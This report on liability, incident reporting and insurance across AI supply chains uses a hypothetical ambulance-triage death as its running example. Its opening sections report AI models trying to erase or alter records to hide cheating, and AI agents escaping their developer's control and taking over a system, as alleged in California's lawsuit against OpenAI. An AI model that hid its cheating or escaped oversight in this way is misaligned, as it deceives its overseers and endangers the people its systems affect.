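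The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. OpenAI reported in August that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. The office may still have been right, since the question of catastrophic risk remained open. But Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is hard to answer. A developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception until it has investigated, and a report is meant to get the facts to people who can investigate. Arnold and Llerena would require a short notice of any unexpected incident that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, even if it harms nobody.

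The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, too, has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. None of the allegations has been proved. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators the details. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

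The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's account, its own alert on July 19 started the investigation that led it to Hugging Face. Both may be partly true, since OpenAI noticed the strange activity itself but learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement and needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two.

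The state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither requires a contract between OpenAI and the people at risk. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. In either case, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

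OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behavior. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the detailed reports that the company and outside researchers had published. Other developers did have similar incidents, including Anthropic in its tests with Irregular, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident.

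### Should every party report directly?

If the ambulance service, the vendor, the host and the developer each had to report a death, one person's holiday couldn't stop the authority from learning of it for two weeks. An authority could also combine facts that no single firm has. In July, Hugging Face told law enforcement about an unknown attacker, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had known since July 5 that agents had taken over one of its systems. It told the maker of the faulty software the next day, but nothing in its account suggests that it told a regulator.

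Sharing those facts would have helped identify the attacker a few days sooner at most, and the attack was already over. An earlier report might have done more good. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover on July 5, an official might have asked why it was safe to resume the tests on July 7. That would have required an office whose staff understood the report and had the power to act on it, and California may not have had one.

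The authority would get four reports about the same death, each with a different time and theory, but this seems manageable if the service issues a reference number in its first call and everyone uses it. The differences could even be useful, since they would show what each firm knew and when. A bigger problem is that a developer with thousands of business customers would hear of many deaths in which its model played a trivial part or none, and if it reported them all, the report of the stroke could be lost among them. The host would usually have nothing to add beyond its logs.

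The more serious objection is that people stop writing things down when they expect their words to appear in a lawsuit. The Commission says that reporting an incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, and the American device rules have a similar provision. These provisions offer limited protection, because a family's lawyer may still be able to obtain the report and quote from it. OpenAI gave investigators a figure of more than 80 incidents, and other developers' lawyers will also have noticed that this figure is now in a complaint against the company.

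But saying less hasn't protected OpenAI either, since the complaint also criticizes it for withholding details. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A duty that applied to all companies would remove that disadvantage. They also recommend keeping reports confidential where necessary and letting companies send a simple notice first, then a full account after the emergency.

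In the ambulance case, it would probably be best for the service and the vendor each to send a short notice directly, followed by one full investigation. The vendor would lead the investigation, and the host and developer would have to assist. Each notice would give the time of the call, the ranking, the software version and what happened to the patient. It should have no field for the cause, because nobody knows the cause on the first day and legal review of the wording could delay the notice by a week.

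## Who pays the injured person and who pays in the end

Suppose the investigation into the stroke patient's death faults the ambulance service for falling behind with its comparisons, the vendor for rushing an update, and the developer for knowing that its new model handled slurred speech badly and telling nobody. The patient's family can claim compensation, and whoever pays them will want some of the money back from the others.

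The family didn't sign the firms' contracts, so those contracts generally can't reduce its claim. But the firms can agree to divide the cost among themselves in almost any way, and how much each one pays may have little to do with who caused the death.

### Shared debts and promises to pay

If a court awards the family 10 million and holds the three parties jointly and severally liable, the family can collect the whole amount from any one of them. If they are only severally liable, each owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one of them can't pay. If the vendor's share is 3 million and it has gone bankrupt, the family receives 7 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the family can still collect 10 million, and the ambulance service and the developer have to cover the vendor's 3 million.

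California mixes the two. In most injury cases where several defendants are at fault, they are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost income, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

A party that has paid more than its share may be able to recover some of the money from the others, which is called a right of recourse. Contracts can widen or narrow that right. A warranty is a promise that a product meets some standard, and the customer can make a claim if it doesn't. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims named in the contract, such as lawsuits by patients. A liability cap is the most that one party will owe the other.

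### Whom the family can sue in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that reach the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

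The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles an old argument by including software in its definition of a product. Under its introductory recitals, this holds even if customers only reach the software through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The vendor might argue that a ranking is merely information, which is not a product, but that argument looks weak because the family's complaint is about the program that produced the ranking.

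| Party | Can the family sue it under the Directive? | What it might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, as the product's manufacturer | The software was as safe as the public is entitled to expect |
| Developer | Yes, if its model is a defective component that made the product defective | The vendor's design caused the defect |
| Cloud host | Perhaps, if it brings a foreign developer's model onto the EU market or sells it under its own name | It did neither |
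| Ambulance service | Normally not | It only used the software |

The family can sue the developer as the maker of a component even if the developer is in California. They can also sue the company that imported the component into the EU or the developer's authorised representative there. A distributor is liable only if the family asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month.

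The ambulance service could well be a manufacturer if it wrote its own ranking program, because the Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Public funding wouldn't necessarily exempt it, since the recitals treat products made for a publicly financed service as having an economic character. In a blog post, Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) reassures businesses that using AI internally doesn't make them manufacturers, which is right for a business that uses somebody else's tool.

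A service that substantially modifies the vendor's software outside the vendor's control, and puts it into use, also becomes a manufacturer. The Directive uses the test for substantial modification in product safety law, where one exists, so fine-tuning that makes the service a provider under the AI Act would probably make it a manufacturer under the Directive too. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

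If the service did none of this, the family can sue it for negligence under national law, which the Directive does not change. They may prefer to sue the service because it is the party they know, but they would have to prove it was careless.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to private property and to data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool because of age would have to claim under a different law, as would the ambulance service if it lost money because the software failed.

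### Proving that a ranking was defective

Even a good ranking program will sometimes be wrong, so one wrong answer doesn't necessarily make it defective. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the software missed 4% of strokes and experienced call handlers missed 8%, the vendor would have a decent argument that the public could expect no better. If an update had raised the software's miss rate from 4% to 12%, that argument would be much harder to make. The Directive lists factors for courts to consider but doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide how to apply the test to systems that everyone knows make mistakes.

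Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The family might therefore obtain test results from the developer that the ambulance service had no contractual right to see.

The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if the family faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. According to the European Union's recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or which of its features make causation hard to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

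If the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a vendor that ignored them to save money could lose far more in court than it saved.

### Defects that arrive with an update

Under the usual rule, a manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. For example, a kettle maker isn't liable for a cable that somebody damaged later. The Directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software, including updates, or to the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

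Control has a wide meaning. A manufacturer has it if it supplies an update, authorises or consents to someone else's update, or is able to supply updates itself. A vendor that uses a model alias has presumably consented to each new version, so it would be liable for a faulty one even if it learned of the change only afterwards.

The harder case is a vendor that chose a fixed version of the model, which the host then silently replaced. The vendor could argue that it never consented to the change. The recitals partly support that argument, since making a connection possible doesn't by itself amount to consent. But the vendor can still update its own product, which is enough for control under the definition, so a court might hold it liable anyway. The family could also sue the developer if the new model was defective.

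The Directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but it makes manufacturers liable if the lack of one causes harm. The recitals make an exception for cases where the product's owner didn't install an available update. If the ambulance service refused the vendor's stroke fix, the vendor would have a good defence to a claim based on the missing fix.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor can't rely on its own ignorance. A developer might use this defence for a failure that no known test would reveal, but hardly for a failure on slurred speech, which anybody can test.

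### Several firms liable for the same death

When a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of both can be jointly and severally liable. The family could collect the full award from either the vendor or the developer. Neither can reduce the award by pointing out that the ambulance service was also careless, because Article 13 of the Directive rules out reductions for a third party's acts. The award can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was partly to blame.

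No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and national law can't cap it. The family generally has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

After one company has compensated the family, it can seek recourse from the other liable companies under national law. The Directive contains one explicit limit on this right. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse from that company. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies.

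This protection suits cases where a carmaker buys a program from a start-up. In AI it will often be no help, because the vendor may be the start-up and the component may come from one of the largest companies in the world. The text doesn't address whether a large developer can obtain a similar waiver, or cap the amount the vendor can recover from it at a trivial sum. One could read the exception as implying that only small companies may have waivers. It is safer for a vendor to assume that national contract law governs the question, and that a clear cap will usually be enforceable between businesses.

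The ambulance service has no right of recourse under the Directive, because that right belongs to manufacturers and other "economic operators" and the service only used the software. But the Directive also allows a claim by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights by law or contract. If national law gave the service the family's rights once it had paid them, the service could sue the vendor for a defective product. The vendor would reply that the service had agreed to a cap on the vendor's liability, and the service would answer that no cap can limit the family's claim. It isn't obvious who would win.

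### Where the Directive has become law

Member states had to pass their own laws by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three countries that had finished, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), which calls it the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft in November, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent parliament a bill.

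An EU directive normally can't create duties for a private company until a country passes a law to implement it. If a stroke patient dies in a country that hasn't done so, her family may have to sue the vendor under the old law, although judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The old rules also continue to apply to products already on the market. They may therefore still cover software that went on sale in 2025, perhaps until the vendor substantially modifies it, which the recitals treat as creating a new product.

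National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for claimants to show that proving their case is excessively difficult.

The EU's proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, which could have helped a family suing the ambulance service itself. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such rules after several incidents with AI agents. That same month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over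 bringing the rules back.

### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's sponsor, said in a statement from her office that AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

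The law applies to everyone in the ambulance case who built, changed or used the ranking system. It stops them from blaming the model, but it doesn't by itself make any of them liable. The family still has to prove a legal claim, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences, so the service could argue that an ambulance would have come too late even with the right ranking. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also present evidence of other parties' fault, which would let the developer blame the vendor.

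Foreseeability remains a possible loophole. A developer could avoid the forbidden argument and claim instead that nobody could have foreseen what its model would do, which is nearly the same argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a good answer based on the law in several countries, where a defendant needs to have foreseen the kind of harm but not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who deploys an unpredictable system can foresee that it may act unpredictably. A vendor of emergency software could foresee that a wrong ranking might delay an ambulance.

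### How courts and regulators have placed the blame

Companies that deploy AI have had little success in blaming the tool. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt sued, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also had no reason to consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should contribute, because none was a party to the case.

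The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside vendors to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed or accused innocent customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint in December 2023. According to the complaint, one vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty that the results were accurate, and Rite Aid had not tested their accuracy itself. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The order now has little practical effect because the company closed its last stores in 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

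The disclaimer may have protected the vendor from claims by Rite Aid, but the regulator treated it as a warning that Rite Aid should have heeded. An ambulance service that signs a similar disclaimer should expect a court to ask what it did to check the software.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a vendor of software that employers use to screen job applicants. He says that more than 100 employers rejected him after using the software, and that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Neither ruling found that Workday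 had discriminated.

The agency argument resembles the American rule for clinical trials, under which a contractor that takes over a sponsor's obligation is directly responsible for it. The argument would apply better to a vendor whose software ranks the calls than to a developer whose model only processes text. Under this argument, rejected applicants could still sue the employers as well.

The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker and also Google, where the maker's founders had worked on the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they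 had agreed to settle.

The ruling shows that supplying technology for someone else's product may be enough to bring a company into court. It doesn't establish how much involvement would make a developer liable, because no trial took place. The companies didn't disclose the terms of the settlement, so outsiders can't tell how much each paid.

### What AI companies promise their customers

Standard terms are much less generous than the law is to injured people. By 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally limited liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, but not against claims by a patient injured by a wrong answer. In March 2025, the lawyer Olga Mack, citing figures from the contract-data company TermScout,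 reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability.

Indemnities can also protect the larger company. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, the customer had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications. If a family had sued OpenAI over a vendor's ranking product, OpenAI could have tried to make the vendor pay, even though the vendor might have thought of the contract mainly as protection for itself.

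JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Directive wouldn't change that, because it covers harm to people, not lost money. For purely financial losses between businesses, the contract usually determines who bears the loss.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #20* (2025) suggests that deployers ask providers for indemnities against breaches of the AI Act that stem from design flaws. Such an indemnity shifts only the cost of a breach, and a small customer will rarely have the bargaining power to get one.

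### Why paying first can mean paying nearly everything

In the stroke case, suppose the family's loss is 10 million, and an expert attributes 20% of the fault to the ambulance service, 30% to the vendor and 50% to the developer. If each party paid in proportion to its fault, the service would pay 2 million, the vendor 3 million and the developer 5 million.

The contracts, however, cap the vendor's liability to the service at 200,000, which is one year's fees, and the developer's liability to the vendor at 50,000, which is what the vendor spends on the model for this customer in a year. For simplicity, the vendor buys directly from the developer, neither supplier can claim against its customer, and no party can bring a claim outside its contracts.

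The family sues the service, which pays the full 10 million. The service recovers 200,000 from the vendor, so it bears 9.8 million. The vendor bears 150,000 after recovering 50,000 from the developer, which pays 0.5% of the loss although it was responsible for half the fault.

| Whom the family collects from | Service bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance service | 9.8 million | 150,000 | 50,000 |
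| Vendor | Nothing | 9.95 million | 50,000 |
| Developer | Nothing | Nothing | 10 million |
| Anyone, if shares follow fault | 2 million | 3 million | 5 million |

The final division of the cost depends almost entirely on whom the family sues. Joint liability helps the family by letting them choose, and the caps then leave most of the cost with the party they chose. They will often pick the ambulance service because they know its name, or the developer because it has the most money, and neither reason depends on who could have prevented the death.

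The service would pay much less if it had a right to claim outside the contracts. Some legal systems let a party that has paid seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The service never agreed to the developer's cap, so it might recover the developer's full 5 million and end up paying 4.8 million. That is still more than twice its share, because the vendor's cap still applies. The service should ask a lawyer whether its contract gives up contribution claims, as well as how large the cap is.

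Raising only the vendor's cap can shift the uncovered loss from the service to the vendor. If the vendor agreed to cover up to 8 million but the developer's liability to it was still capped at 50,000, the vendor would bear 7.95 million of an 8 million loss. A small vendor would probably go bankrupt before paying that much, and the service would be unable to collect what it was promised. The caps along the chain need to match, or somebody needs insurance for the difference.

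As defenders of caps would point out, a vendor earning 200,000 a year from a customer can't take on an 8 million risk for nothing, but the price of carrying that risk may be manageable. If each customer had a one-in-500 chance of such a loss each year, a promise to cover the 8 million would cost the vendor an average of 16,000 a year per customer, or 8% of the fee. An insurer would charge more, since it has expenses and can't be sure of the odds. With forty customers, the vendor could expect one such loss about every twelve and a half years. It could hardly save enough on its own, but an insurer with many clients could spread the cost.

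### TGN1412 and the sponsor that ran out of money

In a 2006 drug trial, the party responsible for the injuries couldn't pay for them. On March 13 of that year, six healthy men received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. All six became critically ill within hours as their immune systems attacked their own bodies. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

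The sponsor was TeGenero, a small German company, and the contract research organization Parexel ran the trial. It was clear who held the main responsibility. But TeGenero had no product to sell and was unlikely to attract investors after the trial. It filed for insolvency that July. Its insurance cover was reportedly £2 million, or about £333,000 for each man if split equally.

Lawyers for some of the men turned to Parexel, which still had money, because the party that was clearly responsible had little. But a claim based on fault would have been difficult, because British investigators found no error in making or giving the drug that explained the reactions. They concluded that the most likely cause was an effect in humans that nobody had predicted.

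European law already required trial sponsors to arrange insurance or an indemnity before starting. The requirement gave the men some cover, but it didn't ensure that the cover matched the harm. A sponsor has to guess beforehand how bad an accident could be, and a small company has a strong incentive to guess low.

A single bad update could put a young AI vendor in TeGenero's position. The Product Liability Directive reduces the risk to the family by letting them also sue the developer if the model itself was defective. If the fault lay only in the vendor's ranking rules, the developer would owe nothing and the family would have to rely on the vendor's insurer. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people who can't get compensation from a solvent company, but the Directive doesn't require them to.

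### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business policies often don't mention AI, so a vendor may find out whether it is covered only after making a claim. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, sometimes by explicitly excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using optional wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for much of the industry. The broadest of these exclusions applies to bodily injury, the type of loss in the stroke case. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a still broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

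Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools fail. These insurers usually want to assess the system first, which could give a vendor a financial reason to test it properly. They find the cover hard to price because many claims could arrive at once. House fires mostly happen separately, but one faulty model could injure customers of hundreds of vendors in the same week.

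The new European rules also complicate existing insurance policies. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a December notice to German insurance brokers on the website FinanzNachrichten, warned that businesses could face new liability risks and gaps in their cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

The ambulance service's contract should require the vendor to carry insurance. The policy limit should be at least as high as the liability the vendor has agreed to accept, and the cover should continue for several years after the contract ends, because a family may sue long after the death. A limit of 10 million gives little protection if forty ambulance services share it and the same update harms patients at several of them. The service should also read the full policy, because a one-page certificate can list the limit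 but leave out an exclusion for AI.

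## Which party should hold a duty

Preventing harm depends more on which firm has a duty to act beforehand than on insurance and liability caps, which determine who bears the loss afterward. Four common principles assign that duty to whoever controls the hazard, whoever knows about it, whoever can prevent it most cheaply, or whoever can pay for the harm.

### Control and knowledge

The argument from control is that a duty protects people only if its holder can change what happens. The developer can retrain a model and the ambulance service can't, so the duty to remove a flaw from the model should go to the developer. Giving it to the service would punish the service without helping any patient. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains much of the Act this way. Developers answer for how they design and train their models, while deployers arrange human oversight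 because only they control the place where people use the system.

But a firm can give up control. Teichmann attributes the Act's lighter duties for openly published models to this loss of control. If duties strictly followed control, a developer would have fewer of them after making a dangerous model impossible to recall. It is better to assign each duty according to who had control when the relevant decision was made. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor every later use, but it controlled the model until release, so it can still have a duty to run pre-release tests.

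AI agents raise a similar difficulty. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may enlist other agents to reach its user's goal. When it does, possibly nobody controls the step that causes the damage. But whoever decided how much freedom to give the agent can still hold a duty because of that decision.

According to the argument from knowledge, the duty should go to whoever knows of the danger or could reasonably foresee it, because nobody can guard against a danger they couldn't have foreseen, and punishing them for it won't make them more careful next time. An objection is that this gives firms a reason not to look for dangers. A developer that never tests its model on slurred speech, for example, never learns that the model misses strokes. Courts can respond by holding firms to what a reasonable test would have revealed, but somebody still has to run the test, and the principle can't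 determine who, because nobody knows the result yet.

Knowledge is usually easier to transfer than control. A developer can email its test results to a vendor, but it can't hand over the ability to retrain the model. If one firm knows of a danger and another can remove it, the first should normally have a duty to warn and the second a duty to act.

### The cheapest avoider

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that an efficient society would minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A firm that has to bear the cost of an accident will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents. The cost of an accident should therefore fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with the others to correct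 a mistake. Calabresi and Hirschoff based a test for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) on the same idea of a cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose a flaw in a model causes an average of 10,000 in harm at each organization that deploys it. The developer can remove the flaw everywhere for 200,000, or each deployer can install a filter for 4,000. Either precaution alone would prevent the harm.

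| Deployments | Harm if nobody acts | Filters everywhere | Developer's fix | Cheaper avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 | Deployers |
| 30 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | Deployers |
| 50 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Neither |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | Developer |

The developer can prevent the harm for less than the deployers combined only if there are more than 50 deployments. With fewer than 20, the developer's fix would cost more than the harm. A popular model has thousands of deployments, so the developer can nearly always fix a flaw that affects all of them for less than the deployers can, even if its fix costs far more than 200,000.

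The rule about bargaining matters because lawmakers won't know these figures. Suppose they wrongly make the developer pay for the harm when there are only 30 deployments. The developer could offer each customer a discount of 5,000 for installing a filter. It would spend 150,000 instead of 200,000 on the fix, and each customer would come out 1,000 ahead. If lawmakers instead wrongly make 200 deployers pay for the harm, those deployers could save a total of 600,000 by each paying the developer 1,000 for the fix. But someone would have to organize 200 firms, and each would be better off letting the other 199 pay.

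So if lawmakers are unsure which party should hold a duty, wrongly assigning it to the developer is easier to correct than wrongly assigning it to another party. This holds only if the developer can reach its customers and check that they installed the filter, which is harder if it sells through cloud hosts.

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Nuno Garoupa, 2007) shows that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, both may do nothing if neither knows the other's costs and a court decides afterwards which could have prevented it more cheaply. Suppose each deployer in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that the court will hold the deployers liable. It expects to pay 3,000, which is less than the cost of a filter. With 60 deployments, a developer that puts its own chance at 30% expects to pay 180,000, which is less than the cost of its fix. Neither the deployers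 nor the developer acts, and 600,000 in harm goes unprevented.

A precaution by either party also protects the other from liability, so each is tempted to wait for the other to act. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". They would have a regulator set the required precaution in advance and fine any party that omits it, even if nobody is hurt. They admit that they are describing an ideal regulator, and a real one might be captured by the industry. Their model also rules out negotiation, which makes sense for two drivers about to collide but not for a vendor and its supplier. Firms in a supply chain can sign a contract that names the responsible firm before anything goes wrong, which removes most of the guesswork about who should act.

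The cheapest avoider may also be the person who gets hurt. If patients could avoid most of the harm by phoning twice, efficiency alone might leave the cost with them. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a society may also care about how costs are distributed, and may want everyone to be entitled to bodily safety regardless of which arrangement is cheapest.

### When neither precaution works alone

Suppose the developer's fix and the deployer's filter work only when used together, a case economists call joint care. The threshold of 50 deployments no longer applies, because neither firm can prevent the harm alone. Both precautions together cost 200,000 plus 4,000 per deployment, so they are worth buying only with 34 or more deployments. With fewer, the firms must choose between accepting the harm and not using the system.

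With 60 deployments, the two precautions cost 440,000 and prevent 600,000 in harm. If the developer bears all of the harm, deployers have no reason to install filters unless the developer pays them to. If deployers bear all of it, the developer has no reason to produce the fix. Sharing the harm can give both a reason to act if the developer's share is between a third and 60%, because each party's precaution then costs less than the harm it would otherwise bear.

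Even with a good split, each party's precaution is worthless without the other's. A deployer that doesn't trust the developer to act will skip its own precaution and save 4,000, and a developer that doesn't trust its customers to act will skip its own and save 200,000. Giving each party a separate duty, enforceable whatever the other does, gives both a reason to expect the other to act.

### Firms too poor to be deterred

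The argument from ability to pay rests on the premises that injured people need compensation and that the threat of having to pay makes firms careful only if they have something to lose. The economist Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm whose assets can't cover its liability may take too little care, and may take on risky work that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. A firm with assets of $30,000, for example, treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 as if it cost $30,000.

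Suppose a wrong ranking could make a vendor liable for 10 million, and a better testing program costing 60,000 a year would cut the annual chance of such an error from 2% to 1%. The program would prevent an average of 100,000 in harm a year, so it is worth buying. But under strict liability, a vendor with assets of 4 million can't lose more than that, so it would save an average of only 40,000 a year by testing and would skip the tests.

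Under a negligence rule, the same vendor would owe nothing if it had tested properly. Skipping the tests would expose it to an average loss of 80,000, so it would test. Testing becomes worthwhile for the vendor at 3 million in assets under negligence and 6 million under strict liability, so a vendor with 1 million would skip the tests under either rule. The EU's Product Liability Directive is closer to strict liability, which is better for the patient's family but may give a small vendor less reason to be careful.

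Such a vendor also has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If a vendor with 4 million in assets bought full cover for a 10 million loss, 60% of its premium would cover losses it would never have paid. Making insurance compulsory solves this, but Shavell warns that it can make vendors less careful if the insurer can't see how much care they take. A fully insured vendor whose premium never changes has no financial reason to test anything. An insurer could confirm that the vendor had replayed a thousand calls through a new model, but it would struggle to tell whether anyone had thought hard about the results.

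Another remedy is to make a richer firm liable as well, which in an AI supply chain usually means the developer or the host. But a firm that can pay for a harm may not be able to prevent it. A developer that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might raise its prices for everyone or refuse to serve hospitals. Shavell expects the remedy to reduce risk only to the extent that the richer firm can control what the poorer one does. Developers have some of this control because they could require proof of insurance before allowing their models in emergency services. Requiring vendors to hold large assets would be cruder because it would also shut out small vendors that could afford the average cost of their errors but not the worst case.

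A party's ability to pay is therefore a good reason to make it guarantee a small vendor's liabilities, but a poor way to choose who does the testing.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that regulating the firm closest to the patient can make the product less safe. The model has a developer, a vendor and a regulator. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue, the developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the vendor can raise it further. Either firm can refuse the deal, in which case both earn nothing.

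In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The firms' profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

vendor: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the safety level the developer reaches, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improvements. The squares make each further improvement cost more than the one before. Both firms care only about profit and can predict how the other will respond.

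The table sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and splits the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the vendor | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the vendor | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the vendor | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

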